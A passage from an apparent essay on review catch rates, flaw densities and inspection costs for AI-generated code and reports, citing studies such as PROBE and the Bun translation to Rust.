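Bad fixes introduce new flaws, and they introduce the most after a good review because more flaws get repaired. If 7 percent of repairs introduce a new flaw, which is Jones's average, the number left rises from 6 to 8 at a catch rate of 85 percent, from 17 to 19 at 57 percent, and from 28 to 29 at 30 percent. If a quarter of repairs are bad, reviewers who catch 85 percent of flaws leave 14 or 15 instead of 6. The new flaws go unreviewed unless the team also checks the repairs.

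AI systems also make bad fixes. Patel and colleagues gave AI models the original programming tasks behind the 212 defects, then had some of the models review and repair their own finished code. With this extra step, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 completed the task and avoided the known defect in 76 cases, up from 52, but the total number of tasks it completed fell from 165 to 145. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task and avoided the defect in 51 cases, up from 39, but its total fell from 179 to 148. Some repairs evidently broke working code, so rerunning the tests after every AI repair is worthwhile.

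### Repeated reviews

If reviews are independent and every flaw is equally easy to find, repetition works very well. Each review at 57 percent leaves 43 percent of what the previous one left. But suppose that half of the 40 flaws are easy, with a 90 percent chance of being caught in each review, and half are hard, with a 24 percent chance. The average is still 57 percent, and the first review does just as well, but later ones do much worse:

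| Reviews | Flaws left, all equally easy | Flaws left, half easy and half hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.2 | 17.2 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 11.8 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 8.8 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 5.1 |
| 10 | under 0.1 | 1.3 |

After five reviews, the chance that no flaw remains is 55 percent in the first case and 0.3 percent in the second. The average number of remaining flaws falls below one after 5 reviews in the first case and after 11 in the second.

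Later reviews can also make an output seem to have fewer flaws than it does. In the mixed case, the fifth review finds only one or two flaws. A manager who applied the 57 percent rate to that result would conclude that about one flaw remained, when there would be five.

Recent tests of AI reviewers fit the mixed case much better. Paina, Müller and colleagues (*PROBE*, 2026) took 20 open-source projects as they stood at the start of 2025 and listed 2,457 bugs that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. AI models then searched the old versions. One run of Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 found 15.9 percent of these bugs on average, and five runs together found 26.7 percent. Five independent runs would have found 58 percent if all the bugs had been equally easy to find.

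Different models also tend to find and miss the same bugs. Another model found 87 percent of the bugs that nine runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna all found, but only 5 percent of those that all nine missed. Switching to another company's model therefore doesn't guarantee an independent review.

Agreement between AI reviewers is a poor guide to their catch rate for the same reason. On average, a second run of GPT-5.6 Luna repeated 57 percent of the first run's findings. The two-reviewer capture-recapture formula therefore gives an estimate that each run caught about 57 percent of all the bugs, but a run caught 7.6 percent of the bugs that maintainers fixed.

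### Checks of a different kind

A flaw survives several checks only if every one of them misses it. Wagner's model of combined techniques therefore multiplies, for each flaw, the probabilities that the individual checks will miss it. The result depends on whether the checks have the same weaknesses. Suppose the first reader faces the same 20 easy and 20 hard flaws, and the second check also catches 57 percent on average:

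| Second check | Flaws left of 40 |
|---|---|
| Has the same strengths and weaknesses as the reader | 12 |
| Is equally good at finding every flaw | 7 |
| Catches 90% of the reader's hard flaws and 24% of the easy ones | 3 |

Even a weaker check can catch more of the remaining flaws than a second reader. A second reader with the same weaknesses as the first catches only 32 percent of what the first one missed. Tests catch about 50 percent of defects on average in Wagner's survey. If they did equally well on the defects that readers find hard, they would leave 9 flaws, compared with 12 after a second reader.

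Tests also miss flaws, as one large AI-assisted project shows. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude translated Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the language Zig into Rust in 11 days. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which owns it. Two AI reviewers checked every line for errors, and Sumner also read much of the code. The Rust version passed the entire existing test suite, which makes over a million individual checks on each of the main operating systems. The team had written the suite for the original program, so mistakes in the translation couldn't have affected the tests.

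The translation still introduced 19 known regressions, or faults in things that had worked before. One came from a line that looked almost the same in both languages and performed an action inside a debugging check. Rust leaves such checks out of the released program, so the action never happened. Another regression lowered the number of long file names the program could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, a limit that only large projects reached. After the merge, the team added fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs. About 100 billion runs led to around 15 proposed fixes.

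AI reviewers miss different kinds of flaws. Wrong arithmetic and comparisons made up 18.5 percent of the AI findings in Paina and colleagues' experiment but only 9.9 percent of the bugs that maintainers fixed. Missing code for a type of input the program was supposed to handle made up 7.7 percent of the AI findings and 18 percent of the maintainers' fixes. The AI reviewers also reported few bugs that appear only in a particular environment or can be seen only on the screen.

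About 85 percent of the AI findings were real bugs, but the best run found only 20.8 percent of the bugs that maintainers fixed. Claude Opus 5 found 64 percent of the bugs that human reviewers had missed in pull requests. One likely reason for the gap is that a pull request reviewer checks a small amount of changed code, whereas these models had to search whole programs. When a model searched an entire project in one session, it found less than 1 percent of the bugs. Splitting the projects into 740 smaller reading tasks, with background information for each, raised that share roughly tenfold. Dividing a long document in the same way would probably help an AI system find more of its flaws.

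Older static analysis tools can seem more effective than they are. In one study that Wagner cites, three such tools for Java found 81 percent of the known defects but only 22 percent of the most severe ones. On average, two thirds of their warnings were false alarms.

Proof checking is the strongest of these checks where it applies, because a human reader then only has to judge whether the theorem or specification states the right thing.

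### How many flaws AI output contains

The figure of 40 was only an assumption. Paina and colleagues' projects had 2,457 listed bugs in 1.14 million lines of code, which gives a baseline of about 2.2 per thousand lines. The true density was probably higher, because maintainers had not finished fixing bugs when the count ended. Paina and colleagues estimate that maintainers would fix 7,200 to 9,400 within ten years, or 6 to 8 per thousand lines. However, a manual check rejected 12 of 100 listed bugs as mistakes.

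These were established projects whose code had already been tested and used. A fresh AI draft could easily contain more flaws. IBM's inspectors in England found about 22 major errors per thousand lines in new code written by people.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, compared AI-written code with older human-written code of similar size from the same projects. They identified the AI code by comments such as "generated by ChatGPT". CodeQL, a tool that scans for known patterns of mistakes, raised about 10 alerts per thousand lines of AI code and 13.6 per thousand lines of human code. But programmers had chosen to keep this AI code and may have corrected it first. CodeQL can also raise false alarms, and it misses many errors of logic.

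Defect counts from such tools depend heavily on which findings are included. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), human-written Python code had 429,247 defects, more than ChatGPT's code. Leaving out certain frequent findings cut the human total to roughly 227,000, about the same as ChatGPT's.

The best starting point for reports is the 27 percent of ordinary claims that Huang and colleagues found to be unsupported. They deliberately chose important and risky claims, so the share in a whole report is probably lower. But a report can contain hundreds of claims, and even a rate of 13 percent would produce about 40 flaws in a report with 300.

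Other tests of AI reports found many errors. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) compared AI-written conclusions with published Cochrane reviews, which summarise the medical evidence on a question. Between 94 and 100 percent of the conclusions contained at least one claim that the review didn't support, though such a claim could still be true. For three "deep research" systems, 55 to 75 percent of the conclusions contained at least one claim that contradicted the review. If contradictions occur independently, that corresponds to an average of 0.8 to 1.4 contradictions per conclusion. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a test of 100 research tasks in which the best system scored 68 percent for factual accuracy.

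With these densities in place of the assumed 40, the three catch rates give the following results:

| Output | Flaws present | Left at 30% | Left at 57% | Left at 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report of 300 claims, 27% unsupported | 81 | 57 | 35 | 12 |
| Program of 10,000 lines, 2.2 flaws per thousand | 22 | 15 | 9 | 3 |
| Program of 10,000 lines, 10 flaws per thousand | 100 | 70 | 43 | 15 |

An AI-written program with 40 flaws would have about 4,000 lines at the higher density and 19,000 at the lower one. Many AI-written programs are much longer than that.

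### The labour of a full inspection

Bun had 535,000 lines of Zig code. If four people prepare for and inspect every line, the work takes

4 × 535,000 × (1 ÷ preparation speed + 1 ÷ meeting speed)

person-hours. At Fagan's planned speeds for operating-system code, that is about 31,400 hours. At the much faster speeds of the Aetna teams, it is about 7,000. With 2,000 working hours in a year, the range is 3.5 to 16 person-years. Repairs at Fagan's planned rate for code would add more than four person-years.

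Wagner's survey supports the lower end. Code inspections in the studies it covers averaged 13.2 person-hours per thousand lines, which comes to 3.5 person-years for Bun. Fagan's planned speeds for operating-system code imply 59 hours per thousand lines, well above the survey's maximum of 22.

But the reviewers would have to read the Rust version rather than the original, and its roughly 780,000 lines raise the range to 5 to 23 person-years. Sumner estimates that three engineers could have translated Bun by hand in about a year, so formally inspecting the Rust version would take more work than writing it without AI.

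Hiring more people shortens the review but doesn't reduce the total work. Fagan allowed at most two meetings a day, each up to two hours long. At his planned speed, one team would spend about three and a half years on the meetings for 535,000 lines. Around 80 teams would be needed to hold those meetings in 11 days.

AI review costs far less than formal inspection. The most thorough run in Paina and colleagues' experiment covered all 1.14 million lines for $1,185, but it produced 8,285 findings, and someone has to decide which are real and worth fixing. At ten minutes each, that would take about 1,400 hours. This is still much less time than a formal inspection would take, but the run found only a fifth of the bugs that maintainers fixed.

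When a full inspection is too expensive, reviewers can inspect only the parts where a flaw would do the most harm. The calculation then has to treat the unread parts separately, because reviewers catch none of the flaws there. If flaws are evenly spread, a team that inspects a quarter of a program and catches 57 percent of the flaws there catches about 14 percent of the total.

### Whether the old rates apply to AI output

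Nearly all the inspection rates come from human-written work, and AI systems make somewhat different mistakes. Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, compared over 500,000 samples of Python and Java code. The AI code was simpler and more repetitive than the human code, but it had more unused code, leftover debugging statements and high-risk security weaknesses. The human code had more maintainability problems.

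Such differences affect the catch rate. Basili and Selby's results imply rates of 68 and 46 percent for two different mixes of defects. At those rates, readers would miss 13 and 22 of 40 flaws, respectively. This difference is large, but smaller than the one between the 30 and 85 percent rates.

Differences between AI and human code may also be smaller in real projects than in collections of code samples. Mao and colleagues measured more than 50 properties of code and found only small differences between the two. Programmers had already accepted the AI code in their study, but that is also true of much of the AI code that reaches a reviewer.

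The conditions of the review may matter more than the type of flaw. Fagan's teams included the program's designer and coder, who could explain what it was meant to do. With AI-written code, the team may include nobody who knows it well. Bun was a favourable case because its developers knew the original and could compare the two versions line by line. Reviewers have much less to compare against when an AI system writes a program from a short description.

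The physicians' one third and the doctoral students' 53 to 73 percent both fall within the old range of 30 to 85 percent, so the few direct measurements don't suggest that the range is useless. But neither result shows how well an inspection team would do on a long AI-written program.

The old figures are a reasonable estimate of what disciplined readers achieve with training, preparation and enough time. Someone who reads a long AI output alone and in a hurry will probably catch less than 57 percent of its flaws. But the figures are not a strict upper limit. Simpler and more repetitive code may be easier to check, and the doctoral students reached at least 89 percent with AI assistance.

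A team can also measure its own catch rate by planting flaws in a sample of AI output, as Huang and colleagues did. The number of planted flaws has to be fairly large. If reviewers catch 9 of 20, the measured rate is 45 percent, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 26 to 66 percent. If they catch 45 of 100, the range narrows to about 36 to 55 percent.
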